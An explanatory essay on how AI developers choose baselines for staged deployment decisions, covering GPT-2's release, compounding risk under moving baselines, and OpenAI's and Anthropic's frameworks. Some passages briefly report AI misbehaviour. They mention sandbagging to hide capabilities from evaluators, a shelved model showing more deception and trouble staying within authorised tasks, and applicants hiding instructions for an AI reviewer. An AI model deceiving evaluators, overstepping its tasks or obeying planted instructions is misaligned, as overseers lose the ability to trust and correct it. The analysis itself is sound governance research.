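# Shifting baselines in staged AI deployment decisions

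## Judging each AI release against the one before

AI developers seldom release a new system to everyone at once. They release a small model before a large one, give a model to a few testers before opening it to the public, or let it answer questions before letting it act on its own. This is called staged deployment, and at each stage developers decide whether the next step is safe enough to take. That decision depends on a comparison. A tester who wants to know whether a model makes cyberattacks easier has to choose a baseline to compare it with, such as what attackers can do with a search engine or with last year's model.

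The choice of baseline matters more as releases accumulate. A check on the tenth release measures the combined effect of all ten if the baseline is the world before the first release, but only the effect added by the tenth if the baseline is the world after the ninth. With the second baseline, all ten releases can pass because each adds little, even though nobody has measured their combined effect.

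### Why developers release in stages

Releasing an AI system in small steps can expose problems while few people depend on it and the developer can still correct them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a guide to the ways of publishing AI systems, describes the time between stages as a chance to reduce risk, such as by watching for malicious users and researching possible harms. There is no standard interval, and serious research on social effects can take anything from weeks to years. A leak can cut that time short. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) afterwards, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

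OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has given the fullest defence of the practice. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company says it once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive suddenly, and to prepare for it treated early models with more caution than their abilities seemed to require. It now expects a long series of gradually more useful systems. On this view, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and society gets time to adjust, so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

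Staged deployment recently worked as its advocates hope, by OpenAI's own account. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model built for very long tasks and saw misbehaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and monitoring from what it had seen, and then restored limited access. The case is a fair example of how a cautious stage can catch a fault that appears during that stage, but a slow rise in total risk over many releases may produce no such incident.

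Learning by stages also depends on being able to recover from a bad stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses harms such as AI-assisted biological weapons and argues that older industries improved by studying their accidents, but that an irreversible or global accident leaves little chance to do so.

### GPT-2, in four sizes

The best-documented early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and could continue a prompt with a page or more of fairly coherent text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because people might use the full one to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought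 this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. The February announcement didn't include a schedule of stages, but OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" in May.

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (It first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million.) *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

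GPT-2 is a useful case because OpenAI explained each release decision, and the comparison changed from one decision to the next. In May, OpenAI used three baselines for the medium model. It judged the model riskier than the previously released small one and substantially less risky than the unreleased full one. It also said that many other developers could already train something similar.

In August the most notable comparison was with human writing. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. OpenAI became "generally more cautious about releasing language models" because of this result and a finding that another model's news could be more plausible than human-written propaganda. The company still planned to publish the full model within months, but said that a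 partner's findings or malicious use of the August model could change the plan.

By November, OpenAI was judging the new release against the previous one. In a new Cornell survey, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model and 6.07 for the May model. OpenAI wrote that these results made it more inclined to release the full model, since the increase over the August model "seems low". That increase was 0.19 points, while the increase over the May model was 0.84. OpenAI described the full model's score as marginally above the August model's and significantly above the May model's. Its announcement gave no score for the February model, so readers could not calculate the change from the first stage to the last.

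Credibility was one of several considerations in OpenAI's decision, and a credibility score does not measure harm. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it conceded that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had meanwhile released larger models, which weakened the case for withholding this one. OpenAI had also already trained the largest model when the staged release began. Its partners studied that model before its release, and anyone could compare the smaller sizes with it. Developers who release successive generations of models have no finished final model to compare them with, so the habit of comparing each release with the one before it is harder to correct.

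### Four things to compare a model with

Absolute risk is the total risk, and marginal risk is the risk a release adds relative to a baseline. Suppose criminals commit 100 serious frauds of some type a year, and a new model would raise the number to 110. The absolute risk is then 110 frauds a year, and the marginal risk, measured against the baseline of the world just before the release, is 10.

Developers mostly work with marginal risk, and they have decent reasons. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, explains that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence from which to estimate their absolute probability. It adds that a comparison can still be informative when both absolute risks are uncertain. *MARIA* (Chen,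 Ma and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same difficulty for organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Nobody may know how often the old process goes wrong, because outcomes arrive late or the data are incomplete, so it proposes comparing the new system with the old one.

Percentages can mislead, however. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk for dangers that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks. It also recommends that developers state the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

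Williams and colleagues list four kinds of baseline for measuring the risk a release adds. The first is human performance on particular tasks. The second is the world at an earlier date, for instance the models available in 2023. The third is the developer's own previous model. Their example is a 2024 evaluation in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The fourth is a competitor's model, on the reasoning that a release adds little danger if an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is already available.

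Some of these baselines change over time. The world of 2023 is a fixed baseline because later releases do not alter it. A developer's previous model is a moving baseline, since each release becomes the comparison for the next. A competitor's model is also a moving baseline, and the competitor decides when it changes. Human performance stays fixed only as long as the people in the comparison work without AI.

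A new model's risk can be measured against a pre-AI baseline, a world without modern AI systems, or a post-AI baseline, which includes the AI already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that under post-AI baselines, each model may look safe as an increment while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted that it was often unclear whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier systems or only those of its competitors. A company that includes its own in effect leaves the risk from its past releases out of its assessment.

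The question matters in practice because many developers now work under a safety framework, a published policy on which risks they test for and what they do when a limit is reached. Several have issued such frameworks voluntarily since 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers typically use a framework to set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards, and then to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If that decision depends on how much risk a model adds, it also depends on the baseline used for comparison.

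### Ten releases that all pass

Every release can pass a check against the previous one while the total risk rises far above its original level. In a hypothetical case, the risk before the first release is 100, and no release may raise it by more than 10% over the previous release. If every release uses its full allowance, the risk is 110 after the first release, 121 after the second, and 100 × 1.1ⁿ after *n* releases. After ten releases, it is 259, even though every release has passed its check.

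Now add a second check with a fixed baseline. It compares each release with the original 100 and allows a total rise of 50%.

| Release | Risk (start = 100) | Rise over previous release | Limit of 10% | Rise since the start | Limit of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | passes | 10% | passes |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | passes | 21% | passes |
| 3 | 133 | 10% | passes | 33% | passes |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | passes | 46% | passes |
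| 5 | 161 | 10% | passes | 61% | fails |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | passes | 114% | fails |
| 10 | 259 | 10% | passes | 159% | fails |

The fifth release fails the fixed check, because 1.1 to the fifth power is 1.61. The later rows show what happens if the developer uses only the moving check and keeps releasing.

A stricter limit on each release delays the result but doesn't prevent it. If each release may add 5%, the total passes 150 at the ninth release instead of the fifth, and at 1% it does so at the forty-first. A fixed allowance of 10 points per release, measured on the original scale of 100, stops the compounding, but the risk still doubles after ten releases and can rise by 10 points with each later one unless the total itself is limited.

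The example is deliberately simple. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI model to the nearest per cent, and real releases may not use their full allowance. If risk rose by an average of 3% per release, ten releases would add 34% in all. Better safeguards could also make a new model less dangerous than the old one. People might reasonably accept a risk of 259 if the original risk was tiny or the benefits are large, but under the moving check nobody ever shows them that figure.

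The fixed check counts the risk added by the first four releases against the fifth, even though the fifth is no bigger a step than the first. Its developer could fairly object, especially if other companies made the earlier releases. The calculation is the same whether the ten releases come from one developer or ten. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, uses the term "risk creep" for this growth in total risk through many individually acceptable increases. The Forum also argues that a standard frozen in 2023 could hold back a careful developer while less careful ones proceed, and that it takes no account of threats that change for reasons unrelated to AI.

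Ecologists call a similar pattern shifting-baseline syndrome, a term from a 1995 paper by the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly. People take the conditions they first knew as normal, so each generation underestimates how much has disappeared since earlier generations.

The sorites argument in philosophy is related and still older. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) presents it, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding one more grain never makes the difference, so a million grains are not a heap either. Each step looks too small to matter, but the conclusion is plainly false.

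### Other ways for a check to go wrong

In the ten-release example, every tester is honest and every measurement is correct. It therefore differs from three better-known failures, which need different remedies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* raises the possibility of "sandbagging", in which an AI system conceals dangerous capabilities during evaluation. The recorded increase would then be wrong, and better tests might reveal the true one. In the example, though, the recorded increase is accurate, and even a perfect test of the tenth release would show a 10% rise over the ninth.

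A developer might also skip a check, perhaps under pressure to launch. Outside supervision can help prevent this. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* suggests a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors don't have to fear losing access after an unflattering report. Such a board would make checks more dependable, but it would still approve all ten releases if it too compared each model only with the previous one.

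Finally, a developer might knowingly relax its standard. Some safety frameworks allow a company to lower its safeguards when a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Someone has to decide to make that change, and critics can find the decision and dispute it. In the example, the 10% rule stays the same throughout, so there is no such decision to find.

Williams and colleagues describe a "boiling frog" dynamic in which several companies each lower their safeguards a little, each reasonably judging its own contribution small, while the total risk rises unnoticed. Each company knows it has relaxed its own standard but may not know how much risk the others have added.

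## What AI developers compare a new model with

Developers' safety frameworks contain both fixed and moving baselines, often in the same document. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen frameworks refer to competitors' models. This wording allows those companies to take competitors into account, but some of them may never have done so.

Alaga and Chen's 2025 distinction between pre-AI and post-AI baselines and the Frontier Model Forum's warning about risk creep both help in reading the individual clauses of developers' policies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies detailed enough to sort by baseline. OpenAI's main safety framework is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* reached version 3.4 on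 July 8, 2026.

| Policy | What the company is judging | Baseline | Fixed or moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Help for a novice making a known biological or chemical weapon | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Help for OpenAI's own researchers | The same researchers in 2024 | Fixed |
| OpenAI, Preparedness | Whether safeguards are sufficient | Risk from other developers' models, among other evidence | Moving |
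| OpenAI, Preparedness | Whether a model made from an earlier one needs more safeguards | The earlier model | Moving |
| OpenAI, Governance | Help with cyberattacks (lowest tier) | Publicly available resources | Moving |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Whether a model can replace a rare weapons specialist | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Speed of AI progress | Past and expected speeds without significant help from AI | Partly an estimate |
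| Anthropic, 3.4 | Whether a new public model needs its own risk analysis | Models whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public | Moving |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Whether to proceed when industry-wide risk is high | Risk from other developers' models | Moving |

Both companies mostly use fixed baselines to define when a model is dangerous and moving baselines to decide how to respond. A gradual increase in ability over many releases should therefore still cross a threshold eventually, but by then the baseline for deciding how to respond may have moved.

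### OpenAI: the tools of 2021 and the rivals of today

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company must have sufficient safeguards in place before releasing such a model. A Critical model creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place while developing it.

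OpenAI rates a model High for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Suppose that 5% of novices could complete a dangerous laboratory task with those tools, 20% with last year's model, and 24% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 4 percentage points over last year's model and 19 over the 2021 tools. OpenAI's wording calls for the 19-point figure, so the company cannot reduce the measured uplift by adding its earlier models to the baseline. But OpenAI does not give a number for "meaningful", so people could still disagree about whether 19 points is enough.

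The baseline for AI research is also fixed, but it is later. A model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. One way a model can be rated Critical is if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks instead of about twenty, and that pace holds for several months. ChatGPT was already more than a year old by 2024, so the baseline includes any help the researchers got from AI that year, and only improvement beyond that counts toward the thresholds.

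OpenAI sets no baseline year for cyberattacks. It defines a High model as one that removes "existing bottlenecks" to larger-scale attacks. If "existing" means existing at the time of the test, a bottleneck that an earlier model had already removed would no longer count. OpenAI reduces this problem by also naming specific abilities, such as automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Testing for these abilities needs no baseline, because it only checks whether the model can do the task.

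When an OpenAI model reaches High, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group advises whether its safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the model's abilities, the safeguards and "the baseline risk from other deployments", which it estimates by reviewing other companies' models. The review excludes OpenAI's own earlier models, so the company doesn't treat the risk from them as background, but the baseline still rises whenever a competitor releases a dangerous model.

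A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards in an area where a competitor has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor, with information to support that claim.

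The model that gives novices 19 points of uplift is High if OpenAI judges that to be meaningful help, whatever competitors do. But OpenAI can still lower its protection for the model after a competitor's release. The condition about overall risk may not prevent repeated reductions, because each assessment would treat the competitor's model as part of the baseline. The duty to acknowledge each reduction is more useful here, because it would leave a dated public record.

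A footnote covers smaller updates to models that OpenAI has found do not reach High. A new model that OpenAI makes by fine-tuning, compressing or distilling (training one model on another's outputs) such a model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless OpenAI has reason to believe that ability has increased significantly. This is sensible for one update, but in a long series it matters whether OpenAI compares the fifth update with the model it originally tested or with the fourth update, and the footnote does not specify which.

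The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the 2021 baseline for its middle tier of biological and chemical risk. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach. The lowest tiers use a looser comparison. For example, a model falls into the lowest tier for cyberattacks if the help it gives is equivalent to publicly available resources. Those resources now include AI models that anyone can download, so each year a model can give more help and still fall into that tier.

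### Anthropic: a duty to report the total

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed the company to bringing the absolute risk from its own models down to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, ended that commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally.

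Version 3.4 still has fixed reference points. One threshold concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. A footnote illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has access only to the best AI models of 2023. The baseline is therefore fixed, but it already includes AI models such as GPT-4. Anthropic introduced this wording when it revised the threshold in May 2026. The February and April versions had referred to models that "significantly help" such teams, with no date for the comparison.

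Other comparisons still lack a baseline date. For simpler weapons, the threshold remains the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training. Anthropic recommends that developers argue convincingly that such people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using a model. This wording would let a developer compare the likelihood with that in 2023 or last month.

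The Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are the stronger protection against a moving baseline. They cover all its public models together, and some internal ones. For each type of threat, Anthropic must analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It must also acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. In the ten-release example, such a report would give the figure of 259, which the release-by-release check never produces.

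Anthropic's Risk Reports state the total risk, but Anthropic sets no numerical ceiling for it. Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It must also review noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous Risk Report and what they mean for overall risk. The policy does not require Anthropic to compare the current total with the total in the first report, from February 2026, although anyone could compare the published versions.

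Anthropic has extra reporting obligations if it finds that the absolute risk from AI across the industry is high but relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risks anyway. Its Risk Report must then also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare, how that comparison affected the assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

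Ordinarily, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a part in governing the company, must also explicitly approve the report. This is a real check because the two executives can't make the decision alone. Its weakness is that the officer also makes judgement calls on how to interpret the policy, so one of those two executives may decide whether the role is "major" enough to require the extra approval.

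### When a new model needs a fresh analysis

A company also needs a rule for the months between full reports. Under the policy it adopted in October 2024, Anthropic made a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Because the policy counted accumulated improvements, many small ones would together require an assessment even if none was large enough to require one alone.

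The newer versions compare models instead. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires Anthropic to publish a discussion when a new public model is significantly more capable than any model in the most recent Risk Report. That baseline stays fixed between reports. Anthropic revised the rule in May. Under version 3.4, it publishes a separate analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The earlier analysis may be in a Risk Report, a system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards) or elsewhere.

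Suppose the best model in the last Risk Report scores 100 on an ability scale, an increase of 20 points counts as significant, and Anthropic then releases models that score 115, 130 and 145. Under the February rule, the second release needs a discussion because it is 30 points above the last report. Under the current rule, the baseline rises to 115 if the first release's system card analysed the relevant risks, and the second release is then five points short of a significant increase. If the second release has a similar card, the baseline rises to 130 and the third release is also five points short.

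The current rule is better than a plain comparison with the previous model, because a release that Anthropic has not analysed does not move the baseline. If the system card for the first release had left out these risks, the second would again be 30 points above the baseline. But the rule sets no minimum depth for the earlier analysis. A few paragraphs on how little has changed since the last model could count, and so could a series of such analyses. The next Risk Report should correct for this within six months, because it has to cover the absolute risk from all the public models together.

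Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic was using a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded the abilities of Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) announced in its public log of policy changes on February 10 that it was publishing such a report for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. When every new model is compared with the same earlier one, small improvements add up and eventually require a report.

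According to the same entry, Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not reach a threshold then called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 has no threshold for entry-level research. The closest successor to AI R&D-4 requires an argument against sabotage once AI systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and moderate autonomy, which is arguably a lower threshold. Anyone tracking Anthropic's models through 2026 therefore has to switch thresholds in February.

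### A threshold for AI research, in three versions

Anthropic has also changed the baseline for its most consequential threshold, which covers AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. In version 3.0, the threshold was a model that "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". That period had ended, so its rate of progress was fixed, although people could still disagree about how to measure it.

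Readers pointed out that the phrase might mean doubling either the growth of AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) specified the growth of abilities. It also removed the dates and changed the baseline to the rate of progress that Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI. A model could now also reach the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

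The April baseline is counterfactual, so Anthropic has to estimate it. In July, version 3.4 added an observed rate. Progress must now be at least double both the expected rate and the fastest rate Anthropic has seen, over three or more generations of models, without significant contributions from AI. Every version since April has also required that automation plausibly account for much of the doubling.

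The wording can determine whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. Suppose progress averaged 10 units a year from 2018 to 2024, and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI was 12. Growth in computing power has since slowed, so Anthropic would now expect only 7 units a year without AI, but with AI it achieves 15. That rate is below the 20 units required by version 3.0 (twice the 2018–2024 average) and the 24 required by version 3.4 (twice the fastest sustained rate). It meets the threshold in version 3.1 because it is more than twice the 7 units expected without AI.

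Anthropic made the July change with a case like this in mind. It explains in its changelog that the threshold should not apply when overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress is still dramatically faster than it would be without AI, because the trend might well continue instead of accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect runaway progress, but it also means that AI could come to do a very large share of the research without Anthropic reaching this part of the threshold, if progress from other sources fell at the same time.

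All three versions are meant to exclude one kind of moving baseline, in which progress sped up by AI becomes the new normal. Anthropic defines double the rate as two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means growth of 81 times (9 × 9). A company that adopted this faster rate as its baseline would not count another doubling until growth reached 6,561 times (81 × 81) in a year. Anthropic's wording rules this out because a period of rapid progress with significant help from AI cannot become the baseline, though someone still has to decide when that help became significant.

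In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

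METR's reference period overlaps with the one in version 3.0 by only ten months, and programmers were already using AI during METR's period. If AI had sped up progress by 20% in that period, twice that rate would be 2.4 times the rate without AI, and METR's estimate would understate the total change. METR's measure is also narrower than Anthropic's, since a model can improve quickly on well-specified tasks and more slowly on others.

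Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the threshold applies if Anthropic observes "or expects" a doubling. The two November findings are compatible but do not confirm each other, because METR estimated a doubling against a recent period, while Anthropic expected one against a baseline without significant help from AI.

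Under the policy, if a Risk Report covers a model past this threshold and the public version leaves out important information, at least one outside organisation must review the full text. Anthropic must also delay development as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

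These revisions are themselves a series of small steps. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and it promises to record how each differs from the one before. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic calls the April changes mostly clarifications but concedes that the new threshold involves "some substantive changes". In the public log, it says that neither of the main changes significantly altered the substance. Each description is defensible for a single revision, but a reader has to compare the February text directly with July's to see that a threshold with dates had become partly an estimate. Other companies also revise their policies. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third iteration of Google's framework in September 2025, and Google updated it the following April.

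### What the public record leaves out

A company's policies and reports contain only the reasons it is willing to publish. They can show which baseline the company promised to use, and sometimes which one it used, but not what decided the outcome. A comparison with a competitor might get one sentence in the published account even if it was decisive in a meeting, or several pages even if it made no difference.

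Much of the evidence is also confidential. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees but gives the public a less complete version, for reasons that include protecting trade secrets and public safety. OpenAI keeps a record of its Safety Advisory Group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of its procedural compliance, which does not assess whether its decisions were right.

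METR's reviews are valuable because they draw on part of this hidden record. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, from October 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and some examples withheld from the public led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

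That is a judgement of absolute risk, so no earlier release can distort it. But it may not last long. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, each more capable release weakens that conclusion, and a later report could not simply repeat it. METR's work in November supports this concern. It found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Here, too, the public can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

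### Two OpenAI models that did not pass quietly

In 2026, an OpenAI model crossed a fixed threshold. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it was. With suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at this level.

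The Critical threshold for cyberattacks describes an ability and includes no comparison with an earlier model, so it would have applied in the same way if Astra had been only slightly better than its predecessor. The main advantage of such a threshold over the moving checks is that a developer's models can still reach it, however small the improvement from one to the next.

OpenAI's written rules were less ready than its tests. In April 2025 the company had no Critical models and expected to update its framework before it had one. It was to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still preparing the next version in August, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to strengthen its safeguards.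 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes the company working in late September on a framework to codify new training practices. The threshold had not changed, but the model had already reached it while OpenAI was deciding what should follow.

OpenAI planned to release the next model in the series, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported more deception and difficulty in staying within authorised tasks.

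This is good evidence that a check between releases can stop the next one, even at a company under heavy commercial pressure. It is weaker evidence about gradual change, because a comparison with the previous release should catch a model that deceives noticeably more than the one before it.

OpenAI's documents for the surrounding models also build on one another. On OpenAI's *Safety* page, the entry for GPT-6.1 Terra, dated October 26, is an addendum to the system card for GPT-6 Astra. An addendum avoids repetition when two models are similar, but a reader who wants the whole case for the later model has to start with the earlier model's system card.

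## Whether risk should be measured against AI already in use

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to consider competitors' models when deciding how to respond to a dangerous model of their own. Defenders of a moving baseline, which compares each new model with the AI already in use, want to know what a release will change, while critics want to know how much danger AI has created in total. Most arguments for a moving baseline are sound up to a point, but they support a narrower practice than comparing each model with whatever is already in use.

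### What a decision can still change

The basic case for a moving baseline is that a decision made now cannot change what has already happened. Suppose criminals committed 100 frauds a year before AI, a model released last year raised the number to 150, and a new model would raise it to 155. If last year's model stays in use either way, withholding the new one prevents 5 frauds a year. The total increase since before AI would be 55 a year, but a regulator who blocked the new model in the hope of preventing all 55 would give up a possibly useful product for a much smaller benefit than expected.

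This reasoning fits open models best. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, and its developer cannot recall the copies. Williams and colleagues list *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and co-authors, among the works that helped spread the idea of marginal risk in AI. It makes sense for a developer to ask, before publishing an open model, what it would add to the search engines, textbooks and downloadable models that a criminal already has.

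The argument is weaker for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. The developer can still withdraw last year's model or give it better safeguards, so it could prevent some of the 50 frauds the model causes each year. A baseline that strictly followed the principle of "what a decision can still change" would include models that anyone can download and exclude those the developer hosts itself.

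### Comparing without knowing the total

Comparison is often the only measurement available, partly because outcomes arrive late. Chen and colleagues add that the right answer may be too expensive to establish or impossible to know, as when a court cannot learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. An organisation may also prefer not to measure how well its staff perform.

Chen and colleagues present a case study of an organisation in which two people score each application and a third steps in if the scores differ too much. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the researchers had each application scored ten times, reworded and reordered the text, and compared how often the reviewers agreed. The AI was consistent but slightly more sensitive to wording. It agreed with people less than they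 agreed with one another, and it changed how often the third reviewer was needed. It also saved time but introduced new risks, such as applicants hiding instructions to the model in their documents.

A manager could use these findings without knowing the absolute error rate. But the method assumes that the risk of the two-person process is tolerable, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people usually accept such processes because nothing has gone badly wrong or nothing better exists. If the organisation adopts the mixed pair and later considers using two AI reviewers, the mixed pair becomes the existing process, and people may assume that its risk is tolerable too. Evaluators can use the framework to avoid this by reporting differences from several baselines, including a process with only human reviewers. Absolute risk is hard to measure, which is a good reason to make comparisons but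 not a reason to use the latest system as the baseline.

A recent baseline can make measurement harder. In the earlier example of a dangerous laboratory task, 5% of novices succeeded with the tools of 2021, 20% with last year's model and 24% with the new one. A trial comparing the new model with the 2021 tools would need about 50 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A trial comparing it with last year's model would need about 1,700 in each group, because the difference is much smaller.

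With either baseline, measuring risk can take too long. When Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy, it said its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

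The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, which is a fair objection to a baseline fixed at a past date. If frauds rose from 100 in 2023 to 180 today, with 30 of the additional frauds due to more payments moving online and 50 due to AI, a comparison with 2023 would attribute all 80 to AI. A comparison with today's world without AI would correctly attribute 50. That world is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it, but the objection is still not a reason to add last year's AI to the baseline.

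### When a rival's model makes safeguards redundant

If a rival releases a model that gives anyone dangerous help, a company may doubt that refusing to give the same help protects anybody. Williams and colleagues explain that, to justify relaxing its safeguards for this reason, the company must establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

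Each of these is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed one of the company's thresholds. A company knows far less about a rival's model than about its own. Rivals may keep some safeguards secret, and a company under commercial pressure may be tempted to underrate its rivals' safeguards.

Even with perfect information, relaxing safeguards leaves the risk of deliberate misuse unchanged only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two models together.

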